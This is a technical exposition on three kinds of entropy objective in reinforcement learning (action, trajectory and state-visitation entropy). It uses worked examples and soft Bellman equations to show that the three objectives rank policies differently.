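# Entropy of actions, trajectories or visited states: three different objectives in reinforcement learning

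## Decision processes, policies and entropy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the aim of behaving unpredictably, to a degree the designer sets. Entropy is the standard measure of how unpredictable a probability distribution is. An agent's behaviour produces distributions over the actions it takes, the paths it follows and the situations it ends up in, and researchers have built objectives on each of them. These objectives have similar formulas and often share a name, but they favour different behaviour.

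### A robot with two battery levels

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a numerical reward that the agent receives after it acts. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates these with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its two states are high battery and low battery. In either state, the robot can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring it one. When its battery is low, it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it may drain a high battery to low or a low battery completely. If the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot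 and the reward is −3.

"Markov" means that the state must be defined so that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If the robot's chance of running flat also depended on the age of its battery, the state would have to include that age.

The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that any goal can be expressed this way. Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon T. Others never end, so the sum could be infinite. To keep it finite, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) note in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that one can replace the discount with a random horizon by letting the process end at each step with probability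 1 − γ.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Suppose that searching on a high battery drains it to low half the time. Under its policy, the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between searching and waiting when the battery is high, and always recharges when it is low. The robot starts with a high battery, and we follow it through three battery readings and the two actions between them.

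The whole sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, or path. Its probability is a product with alternating factors, one from the policy and one from the environment:

p(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · p(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

The trajectory "high, search, low, recharge, high" has probability 1 × ½ × ½ × 1 × 1 = ¼. The first ½ is the probability that the robot chooses to search, and the second is the probability that the battery then drops to low, which the robot does not control. This example has seven possible trajectories, with probabilities between 1/16 and 1/4.

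Often we care less about the order of events than about where the agent spends its time. The state marginal, or visitation distribution, gives the probability of finding the agent in each state, averaged over time and over runs. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, define it for a run of T steps as

ρ(s) = (1/T) · [P(s₁ = s) + P(s₂ = s) + … + P(s_T = s)].

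For the robot, the chance of a low battery is 0 at the first reading, 1/4 at the second and 3/16 at the third. The average is 7/48, so the state marginal is about 85% high and 15% low. For tasks with no fixed end, *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) uses a discounted average, in which the state at time t (counting from 0) has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. Either way, the marginal does not record the order of the states, so the 85% and 15% don't show whether the low readings came in a row or one at a time.

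### Entropy and divergence, with a coin and a die

Claude Shannon introduced entropy as a measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For a distribution p over a finite number of outcomes it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Papers on reinforcement learning mostly use natural logarithms, which only multiplies every value by about 0.69. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. For n outcomes, entropy reaches its maximum of log n when all of them are equally likely.

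Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same when we split one choice into two successive ones. Only the formula above satisfies all three, up to the choice of unit. The theorem does not specify which distribution to apply the formula to.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

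D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

It is zero when p and q are equal, and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes the result, as the values below show, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

| Distribution p | Entropy of p (bits) | D(p‖fair) | D(fair‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin with 90% heads | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.737 |
| Fair die | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Die showing six half the time, other faces 10% each | 2.161 | 0.424 | 0.350 |
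| Die that never shows six, other faces 20% each | 2.322 | 0.263 | infinite |

The infinite entry arises because the fair die sometimes produces an outcome that has zero probability under the other die. In the opposite direction, the divergence is only 0.263 bits. A designer who wants an agent's behaviour to match a target therefore has to choose the direction in which to measure the divergence.

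In every row, the entropy and D(p‖fair) add up to the entropy of the fair coin or die. More generally, for any distribution p over n outcomes, the divergence from p to the uniform distribution equals log n minus the entropy of p. Lecture notes from the University of Verona use this identity to prove that the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. Maximising entropy therefore means minimising the divergence from p to the uniform distribution.

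Two properties of entropy do most of the work in what follows. The chain rule concerns uncertainty that arrives in stages:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y once we know X, averaged over the values of X. Toss a fair coin, roll a die if it lands heads, and stop if it lands tails. The coin contributes 1 bit and the die 2.585 bits half the time, for a total of 2.292 bits. A trajectory is also a sequence of stages, with the policy and the environment taking turns, so the chain rule can split its entropy into a part from each.

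Concavity concerns mixtures. If we draw from p with probability λ and from q otherwise, the resulting distribution satisfies

H(λp + (1 − λ)q) ≥ λH(p) + (1 − λ)H(q),

which an MIT lecture on information theory derives from the shape of the function −x log x. In words, mixing distributions never lowers entropy below the average of their entropies. It can raise it a good deal. Take a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, pick one at random and toss it. Neither coin has any entropy, but the outcome has a full bit. The same thing can happen with agents: each run may be entirely predictable once it has begun while the collection of runs is widely spread.

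### Why anyone rewards entropy

Eysenbach and Levine note that when the agent can observe the full state of an MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, so maximizing reward alone does not require randomness. Researchers have added entropy to the objective for at least three different reasons.

The oldest of these in practice is to keep an agent trying alternatives while it learns. Many algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy to make actions that turned out well more probable. Suppose the office robot receives three cans early on while waiting and finds none while searching. The update makes waiting more likely, so the robot searches less and collects less of the evidence that would correct the mistake. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), without some added term, these methods reduce the policy's randomness in a way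 that is hard to control and may settle early on a poor solution. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, countered this by adding the policy's weighted entropy to the objective. They reported better exploration and credited the technique to Williams and Peng, who proposed it in 1991.

The problem also occurs in language models, where an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training such models, describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. It also warns that a model whose entropy is too high becomes incoherent. The standard remedy is still the one Mnih and colleagues used, or the closely related soft reinforcement learning, which counts the randomness of future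 actions as well as the present one.

A different motive is to cover an environment before anyone has set a task. Until then, entropy is itself the objective rather than an aid to learning some other task. Hazan and colleagues consider an agent with no reward signal and propose that it learn a policy whose state marginal is as close to uniform as the environment allows. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) presents the same idea as a form of pretraining, in which the agent collects data from all over the environment and the reward comes later. Lee and colleagues allow targets other than the uniform distribution, so that a roboticist could assign little probability to dangerous states.

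Even wide coverage of states does not guarantee that an agent learns about its environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a three-state environment with one unknown feature, which the agent can discover by choosing the right first action. Every policy that maximises state entropy under their worst-case scoring skips that action, goes to a random state that reveals nothing, and stays there.

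The remaining motive for using entropy is to make a policy withstand changes in the environment. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The policy trained with an entropy term for its actions had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

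Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* and took a less favourable view of action entropy. They say it typically scatters an agent's movements around a single dominant route, which helps against small disturbances but fails when something large blocks that route. Their agent with a reward for state entropy often got round the obstacle. Both papers use a manipulation task with an obstacle added after training, and their findings on the benefits of random actions do not obviously agree. At the least, a finding about one kind of entropy does not carry over to another without further argument.

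### Which distribution?

In most papers on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, "entropy" means the entropy of actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the agent receives at every step its reward plus a constant times the entropy of π(·|s), where s is the state it has reached. The tutorial *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) argues that, for agents with bodies, the entropy of the path through states suits physical exploration better than the entropy of actions does. In a review of the field, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) concludes that entropy "is not a single operational object" because its versions are mathematically related but not interchangeable.

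The office robot shows that the three entropies can rank policies differently. The coin-tossing policy above has an action entropy of 1 bit when the battery is high. A deterministic policy that always searches on a high battery and always recharges on a low one has zero action entropy in both states. The coin-tossing policy also has the higher trajectory entropy, 2.63 bits against 1.5, and the deterministic policy's 1.5 bits come entirely from the battery. But waiting never drains the battery, so the coin-tossing policy spends more of its time on high. Its state marginal is 85% high and 15% low, against 75% and 25% for the deterministic policy, which therefore has the higher state entropy, 0.81 bits against 0.60.

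The deterministic policy thus spreads its visits more evenly over the two states. Either policy could be described as having more entropy, depending on which distribution the entropy refers to.

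## Three entropies of one policy and how they are related

The office robot's two policies changed places when we moved from actions and trajectories to visited states. A few exact relations account for this, and all of them follow from the chain rule and the concavity of entropy. For a run s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T under a policy π, the definitions are:

- action entropy in state s: H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over actions
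- trajectory entropy: H(τ) = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), summed over whole trajectories
- state entropy: H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s), summed over states

Action entropy is a separate number for every state, so it does not yet score a policy as a whole. Soft reinforcement learning adds up the action entropies that the agent meets along a run. The result is the cumulative action entropy, also called causal entropy:

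C(π) = E[Σ H(π(·|s_t))], summed over the times at which the agent acts.

We can also compute cumulative action entropy by multiplying each state's action entropy by the expected number of decisions the agent makes there, then summing over states. It therefore depends on where the agent goes as well as on how randomly it acts. An agent can raise it by heading for states that offer many actions.

### How a trajectory's entropy divides

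The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors from the policy and the environment, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum over all trajectories and changing the sign gives

H(τ) = H(s₁) + C(π) + E[Σ H(P(·|s_t,a_t))],

where P(·|s,a) is the distribution of the next state. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of the initial state, plus the cumulative action entropy, plus the expected entropy of the environment's transitions.

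For the coin-tossing robot, the starting state contributes nothing. The first action contributes 1 bit and the second 0.75, because the battery is still high with probability 0.75. The battery contributes 0.5 bits after the first action and 0.375 after the second. The actions therefore contribute 1.75 bits and the battery 0.875, for a total of 2.625 bits.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the same split for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. They recommend using only the causal term when the environment is random, because the transition term biases the policy towards actions with uncertain outcomes. They also multiply each term at time t by a discount γᵗ. Shannon's chain rule has no such factor, so their discounted sum equals the entropy of the trajectory distribution only when γ = 1.

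The word "causal" means that each action's entropy is conditional only on the states the agent has seen so far. Conditioning on the complete sequence of states gives a smaller number. For the coin-tossing robot it is 1.21 bits instead of 1.75, since a drop to low battery shows that the robot had just searched. *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2021) extends the split to agents that receive only partial observations of the state, where the joint entropy of observations and controls is also a sum of two causally conditioned parts.

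A designer can give the two sources of randomness different weights. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) reward α times the action entropy plus β times the transition entropy at each step, discounting future rewards. Setting β = 0 leaves the cumulative action entropy, while setting both weights to 1 gives the discounted counterpart of trajectory entropy.

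### Visits to states, with and without the action

Suppose we record which state the agent was in and also what it did there. If the policy does not change over time, the pair (s, a) has the marginal ρ(s)π(a|s), and the chain rule gives

H(ρ(s,a)) = H(ρ(s)) + Σ ρ(s) H(π(·|s)).

State-action entropy is state entropy plus average action entropy. For a run of fixed length, average action entropy is the cumulative action entropy divided by the number of decisions. The coin-tossing robot makes two decisions, with the battery high 7/8 of the time on average. Its state entropy over those two decisions is 0.544 bits and its average action entropy is 0.875 bits. The sum, 1.419 bits, is the entropy of the three state-action pairs (high, search), (high, wait) and (low, recharge).

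Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization*, turn this into a family of objectives by adding −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s) to the reward. Setting (α, β) to (1, 0) gives action entropy, (0, 1) gives state entropy, and (1, 1) gives state-action entropy. Their β is easy to confuse with the β of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, especially because the two papers share three authors and both describe weighting action and state entropy. In the earlier paper, β multiplies the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, which is a property of the environment, while in the later one it multiplies the entropy of the state marginal. An agent that walks a fixed route through a hundred rooms has zero next-state entropy but high state-marginal entropy.

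The same distinction applies when the objective penalises distance from a reference distribution instead of rewarding entropy. In *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*, Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017) solve the problem with both a divergence between joint state-action distributions and a conditional divergence. The solution with the joint divergence reweights how often the agent visits each state-action pair, while the solution with the conditional divergence reweights only the choice of action within each state.

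State entropy is concave in the marginal but not in the policy, as Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example. Suppose a start state leads to an upper and a lower middle state. The upper state leads to the top or centre end state, and the lower one to the centre or bottom. One policy goes to the upper state a third of the time and from there always to the top. From the lower state, it chooses between the two end states with equal probability. This policy reaches each of the three end states with probability 1/3, and so does its mirror image. If we average their action probabilities state by state, the resulting policy reaches the centre only a quarter of the time, so its distribution over end states is no longer even.

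It is therefore easier to solve for the visit frequencies and then compute the policy as π(a|s) = p(s,a)/p(s). Grytskyy and colleagues prove that every mixture of action and state entropy with non-negative weights is concave in those frequencies.

### Before or after averaging over time

Papers on state entropy differ in another way that can look like a detail of notation. Let d_t be the distribution of the state at time t. One can take the entropy of each d_t and average the results, or average the distributions first and take the entropy of ρ. Concavity fixes the order of the two:

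H(ρ) ≥ (1/T) Σ H(d_t).

Suppose we pick a time step of the run at random. H(ρ) is our uncertainty about the agent's state if we don't know which step was picked, and the right-hand side is our average uncertainty if we do. The gap between them is the information that the time step gives about the state, which cannot exceed log T. For the coin-tossing robot, the three battery readings have entropies of 0, 0.811 and 0.696 bits. Their average is 0.50 bits, while the entropy of the averaged marginal is 0.60 bits.

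The entropy of the time-averaged state distribution can be positive even when the other entropies are all zero. For an agent that walks deterministically down a corridor of eight cells, one cell per step, it is 3 bits, while the action entropy, the trajectory entropy and all the per-step state entropies are zero.

Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019), in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, base their bonus on the per-step distributions because the discounted marginal is hard to estimate. Computed exactly, such a bonus would be zero for the corridor walker, although it visits every cell. In practice they use a learned approximation, so their agents do not maximize the exact quantity. The same inequality holds for Hazan and colleagues' discounted average if we pick the random moment with their discounted weights. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without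 the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni avoid choosing a horizon by using the steady-state distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state.

Islam and colleagues motivate their method with the converse problem, that an agent can explore actions without exploring states. An agent whose four actions all leave it in the same state can have 2 bits of action entropy at every step and zero state entropy.

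### Bounds between paths and visits

Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, connect trajectories with visits. They add up, over the T steps of a run, the entropy of the state-action pair at each step. Calling this sum V, they prove that

H(τ) ≤ V ≤ T · H(τ).

The trajectory here begins in a fixed state and ends with the T-th action. The gap V − H(τ) on the left is the KL divergence from the true trajectory distribution to one that draws each step independently with the same per-step probabilities. It is zero exactly when the steps are independent. The right-hand bound holds because each state-action pair is part of the trajectory, so its entropy cannot exceed the trajectory's. The bound becomes an equality when each state-action pair determines the whole trajectory.

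Two simple agents with T = 10 show both extremes. The first stays in one state and tosses a fair coin between two actions at each step. Its trajectory entropy is 10 bits, and V, the visitation entropy summed over steps, is also 10 bits. The second tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose between two separate corridors, and then walks to the end. Its trajectory entropy is 1 bit, but at each step it is equally likely to be in either corridor, which adds 1 bit to V, so V is again 10 bits.

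Combining these results with the time-averaging inequality, now applied to state-action pairs, gives a range for the time-averaged entropy:

H(τ)/T ≤ H(ρ(s,a)) ≤ H(τ) + log T.

So high trajectory entropy guarantees some spread over state-action pairs, but a wide spread requires trajectory entropy only to the extent that the entropy over those pairs exceeds log T.

These relations also show when the quantities are equal. Cumulative action entropy equals trajectory entropy if the starting state is fixed and the environment is deterministic. If the next state is instead equally random after every action in every state, the two differ by a constant, so the same policies maximise both. State-action entropy equals state entropy when the policy is deterministic. The per-step and time-averaged versions are equal when the state distribution does not change over the run.

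Tiapkin and colleagues ran an experiment close to one of these cases, using a chain of 31 states in which the agent moves left or right and slips in the opposite direction 10% of the time. The slip adds 0.469 bits of entropy after either action, except perhaps at the ends, so favoring some states over others gains little entropy from the slips. The policy with maximum trajectory entropy was almost identical to choosing actions at random. The policy with maximum visitation entropy, which they computed for the time-averaged distribution, spread its visits over the chain far more evenly.

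### Left or Right

The following example can be solved by hand and distinguishes most of these objectives. An agent starts in a state with two actions and receives no reward. Left leads to A, where the only action leads to X. Right leads to B, where the agent has four actions, three leading to Y and one to Z. The run ends at X, Y or Z, and only the agent's choices are random.

Let p be the probability of Right, and h(p) the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Suppose an objective counts h(p) with weight c, and the agent can then collect another L bits after Left or R bits after Right. The total is

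c · h(p) + (1 − p) · L + p · R.

Its slope in p is c · log₂[(1 − p)/p] + R − L. Setting this to zero gives the odds of going right, p/(1 − p) = 2^((R − L)/c). Every figure below comes from this formula.

When we *maximise each state's action entropy separately*, what happens later does not count, so L and R are both 0 and p = 1/2. At B, the agent takes each action with probability 1/4.

*Cumulative action entropy.* Left leads to a forced move, so L = 0. Right leads to a free choice among four actions, so R = 2. The odds of going right are therefore 2² = 4 to 1, and p = 4/5. Compared with an even choice, the agent loses 0.278 bits at the start and gains 0.6 bits at B. The next section uses the soft Bellman equations to solve longer problems in the same way, working backwards.

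*Trajectory entropy* is also highest at p = 4/5, because the start is fixed and the environment is deterministic. This policy makes all five possible trajectories, four of which pass through B, equally likely.

*Final-state entropy* depends only on the distribution of end states. The agent ends in X if it goes left and in Y or Z if it goes right, so the entropy is h(p) plus p times the entropy of the choice between Y and Z. That second entropy is at most 1 bit, which the agent reaches by taking the action to Z half the time. With L = 0 and R = 1, the odds of going right are 2 to 1, so p = 2/3 and the three end states are equally likely.

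*Time-averaged state entropy.* We now look at the agent at one of the three moments of the run, chosen at random. No state can occur at two different moments, so the time-averaging gap takes its largest value:

H(ρ) = log₂ 3 + (1/3) · [0 + h(p) + (h(p) + p)].

The zero is for the start, the next term is for A or B, and the last is for the end state. The choice between Y and Z is again even. Only 2h(p) + p depends on the policy, so c = 2, L = 0 and R = 1. The odds p/(1 − p) are therefore √2 to 1, which gives p = √2/(1 + √2) = 0.586.

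This last figure also depends on how long we observe the agent. If the agent stayed in its end state for nine readings instead of one, the optimal probability would rise to 0.651. With longer stays it approaches 2/3, because the end state accounts for most of the average.

The next table gives each policy's score on every objective, in bits. Trajectory entropy and cumulative action entropy share a column because they are equal here. State entropy does not depend on how the agent splits its choices among the three actions that lead to Y, so the scores assume an even split.

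| Quantity the policy maximises | P(Right) | P(Z) at B | Cumulative action entropy | Time-averaged state entropy | Final-state entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy, each state separately | 0.500 | 0.25 | 2.000 | 2.387 | 1.406 |
| Time-averaged state entropy | 0.586 | 0.50 | 2.029 | 2.433 | 1.564 |
| Final-state entropy | 0.667 | 0.50 | 2.113 | 2.419 | 1.585 |
| Cumulative action or trajectory entropy | 0.800 | 0.25 | 2.322 | 2.283 | 1.371 |

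The policy with the most random actions over the run spreads less evenly over states than all the others, including the policy that ignores the future, because it ends at Y 60% of the time. It ends there so often only because three actions lead to Y. If those three actions counted as one, its optimum would also be 2/3.

Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) count paths this way in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, recording the states but not the actions. In their example with three such paths, the optimal policy assigns probability 2/3 to the action that leads to two of them, which makes all three equally likely. Maximizing "the entropy of paths" can therefore give a probability of 4/5 or 2/3 for the same choice, depending on what the path records.

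Tiapkin and colleagues prove that choosing actions uniformly at random maximises trajectory entropy in a deterministic environment where every state offers the same number of actions. This doesn't contradict the 4/5, because here A offers one action and B offers four.

Their bounds do hold for the policy with p = 4/5 if we give each end state a single dummy action, so that the run has three steps. The entropies of the state-action pairs at the three steps are 0.722, 2.322 and 1.371 bits. Their sum, 4.415 bits, is between the trajectory entropy of 2.322 bits and three times that entropy, 6.966 bits.

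One way to understand the four different answers is to imagine an observer who has to guess something about the agent. Tiapkin and colleagues treat visitation entropy as a game of this sort, between a player who forecasts which state-action pairs will occur and one who tries to surprise the forecaster. In the Left/Right example:

- At p = 1/2, the next action is as hard to guess as possible in each state, whatever follows from it.
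- At p = 4/5, the complete list of actions is as hard to guess as possible.
- At p = 2/3, the destination is.
- At p = 0.586, the agent's whereabouts at an unknown moment are.

### The same choice with a random outcome

In a variant of this example, only the forced move from A changes. Instead of always leading to X, it leads to one of eight end states with equal probability. The agent has no more control than before, but the environment adds 3 bits of entropy whenever the agent goes left.

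Cumulative action entropy does not include those bits. L is still 0 and R is still 2, so p remains 4/5. Maximising each state's action entropy separately still gives 1/2.

For trajectory entropy, L is now 3, and R is still 2. The odds of Right are 2^(2−3), or 1 to 2, so p = 1/3. This policy makes all twelve possible trajectories equally likely, eight through A and four through B. Trajectory entropy counts randomness in the environment as much as randomness in the agent's choices, so an agent with this objective is attracted to environmental noise.

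For final-state entropy, L = 3 and R = 1, so the odds are 1 to 4 and p = 1/5. Each of the ten end states has probability 1/10, and only two of them lie beyond B. For time-averaged state entropy, L and R are the same but c = 2, so the odds are 1 to 2 and p = 1/3.

| Quantity maximised | P(Right), one outcome after A | P(Right), eight outcomes after A | What the policy makes as even as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
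| Action entropy, each state separately | 1/2 | 1/2 | the actions available in each state |
| Cumulative action entropy | 4/5 | 4/5 | the agent's own choices over the whole run |
| Trajectory entropy | 4/5 | 1/3 | complete histories, including chance events |
| Final-state entropy | 2/3 | 1/5 | destinations |
| Time-averaged state entropy | 0.586 | 1/3 | whereabouts at a random moment |

The disagreement is now large. The policy with p = 4/5 has 2.92 bits of trajectory entropy out of a possible 3.58, and 1.97 bits of final-state entropy out of a possible 3.32. The policy that spreads the destinations evenly has only 1.08 bits of cumulative action entropy, less than half the maximum, because it usually goes left, where there are no further choices.

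The weights of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect the two answers, 4/5 and 1/3. With a weight of 1 on action entropy, β on transition entropy and no discounting, the odds of Right are 2^(2−3β). They fall from 4:1 at β = 0, a probability of 4/5, to 1:2 at β = 1, a probability of 1/3. At β = 2/3 the agent chooses the two branches with equal probability. β therefore sets how much the environment's randomness counts relative to the agent's own.

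Trajectory entropy and time-averaged state entropy both give Right a probability of 1/3, but their optimal policies differ at B, where the first uses all four actions equally and the second goes to Z half the time. They agree on the first move only because there are eight equally likely outcomes after A. With n such outcomes, the odds of Right are 4/n for trajectory entropy, √(2/n) for time-averaged state entropy and 2/n for final-state entropy. At n = 16 the corresponding probabilities are 0.20, 0.26 and 0.11, and cumulative action entropy still gives 0.80.

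## The action-entropy bonus in soft reinforcement learning

An algorithm can encourage random actions by adding entropy either to the update that adjusts the policy in each state or to the return, the sum of rewards that the agent maximises. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the first an "entropy cost" and the second an "entropy reward". Most papers describe both as entropy regularisation, although they can produce different policies. In the Left/Right example, the agent goes right with probability 1/2 if entropy is added to the update and 4/5 if it is added to the return.

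### Entropy in the update, entropy in the return

A3C, the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, adds entropy to the update. It is an actor-critic method, which means that it learns a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the return to expect from each state (the critic). After the agent takes action a in state s, A3C moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) · (R − V(s)) + β ∇H(π(·|s)),

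where R is the return that followed and V(s) is the critic's estimate. If R exceeds the estimate, the action becomes more probable. The term with β flattens the distribution over actions in s. R contains only task rewards, so the agent gets no credit for reaching a state where it can act more randomly. Without any rewards, only the flattening remains, and the agent goes right half the time.

Soft reinforcement learning puts the entropy into the return, which becomes

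Σ γᵗ [r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t))],

where α is the temperature. An action now earns more if it leads to states with many options. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed the underlying principle for decisions in which information arrives over time, with the aim of predicting human behaviour. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, brought it to deep reinforcement learning. They stress that methods which maximise only the current step's entropy do not steer the agent towards states where its entropy will be high later.

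Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, interpolate between the two by giving entropy its own discount factor, γ_H. Only the entropy of the current choice counts when γ_H = 0, and the objective becomes that of soft reinforcement learning when γ_H equals the discount on rewards. In the Left/Right example without rewards, the odds of going right are 4 to the power γ_H, so the probability rises from 1/2 at γ_H = 0 to 2/3 at 0.5 and 4/5 at 1.

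The version with entropy in the return does not clearly learn better. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) compared the two versions on a few Atari games, but Yu and colleagues consider the results inconclusive. In a larger study of continuous control, they found that using entropy only in the update worked as well as using it in both the update and the return, or better.

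### The soft Bellman equations

To find the best policy for the soft return, let V(s) be the highest expected sum of rewards and weighted entropies from state s onwards. Let Q(s,a) be the same sum once the agent has chosen action a:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Q leaves out the entropy of the current choice, because the agent has already made it. V includes that entropy, so we obtain V(s) by choosing the action probabilities π(a) that maximise

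F(π) = Σ π(a) Q(s,a) + α H(π).

Schulman and colleagues solve this kind of problem by comparing π with a particular distribution, the softmax of Q:

π\*(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = α log π\*(a) + α log Z. If we substitute this into F, the terms combine into a KL divergence:

F(π) = α log Z + α Σ π(a) log π\*(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a) = α log Z − α D(π‖π\*).

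Only π = π\* makes the divergence zero, so the softmax is the only maximiser. The maximum itself is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

and the optimal policy is π\*(a|s) = exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/α). The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations. When a run has a fixed last step, V is zero after it and we can work backwards from there. For discounted tasks without an end, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that applying the two equations over and over converges to the solution.

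In the Left/Right example without rewards or discounting, the four actions at B all have Q = 0, so V(B) = α log 4. The forced move at A gives V(A) = α log 1 = 0. At the start, exp(Q/α) is therefore 4 for Right and 1 for Left, so the softmax policy chooses Right with probability 4/5. The value of the start is α log 5, where 5 is the number of possible trajectories. In general, when the environment is deterministic and there are no rewards or discounting, exp(V(s)/α) is the number of action sequences available from state s.

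If the environment is random, the equation for Q averages V over the next states. It has no term for the entropy of the transition, so eight random outcomes after A did not change the 4/5.

### What the temperature does

Suppose the agent now earns a reward of 1 for going left. With entropy in the return, Q is 1 for Left and α log 4 for Right, so the odds of going right are 4 · exp(−1/α) to 1. With entropy only in the update, Q is 0 for Right, so the odds fall to exp(−1/α) to 1.

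| Temperature α | P(Right), entropy in the return | P(Right), entropy only in the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.475 |
| towards infinity | 0.800 | 0.500 |

As α approaches zero, V(s) approaches the largest Q(s,a), and the soft equations become the ordinary Bellman equations. The entropy term still matters when actions tie. If both branches gave the same reward, the odds would be 4 to 1 at every positive temperature, whereas at exactly zero any split between them would be equally good. As the temperature approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy therefore approaches the one with the most cumulative action entropy among all policies with maximal reward.

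As α grows, rewards stop mattering and the policy approaches the one that maximizes cumulative action entropy. In this limit, the agent acts uniformly at random if entropy is in the update, but if entropy is in the return, it still goes right four times in five.

The policy depends on the rewards and the temperature only through their ratio, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, multiplying the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policies. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, warn that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance.

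The entropy bonus can make an agent avoid finishing its task. Yu and colleagues built a chain of five states in which the agent receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the far end, where the episode stops. At a temperature of 0.2, choosing actions uniformly at random adds an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. Each extra step therefore gives a net gain of 0.09, so the agent does better by staying in the chain. An agent trained with this fixed temperature made hardly any progress, while a variant that used entropy only in the update learned to reach the end.

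### When every state offers the same number of actions

Suppose there are no rewards, every state offers k actions, and every run lasts for T decisions. The uniform random policy then maximises cumulative action entropy, whatever the dynamics of the environment. Action entropy in any state is at most log k, so the sum over a run is at most T log k, and the uniform policy attains this bound whichever states it visits.

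The soft Bellman equations give the same result, along with the value of each state. After the last decision, V is zero everywhere. Suppose that with m decisions left, V equals m · α log k in every state. With m + 1 decisions left, every action leads to states with this same value, so Q is m · α log k for every action, even if transitions are random. The softmax of equal numbers is uniform, so the policy is uniform and V is (m + 1) · α log k in every state. For a discounted task without an end, V is α log k/(1 − γ) everywhere.

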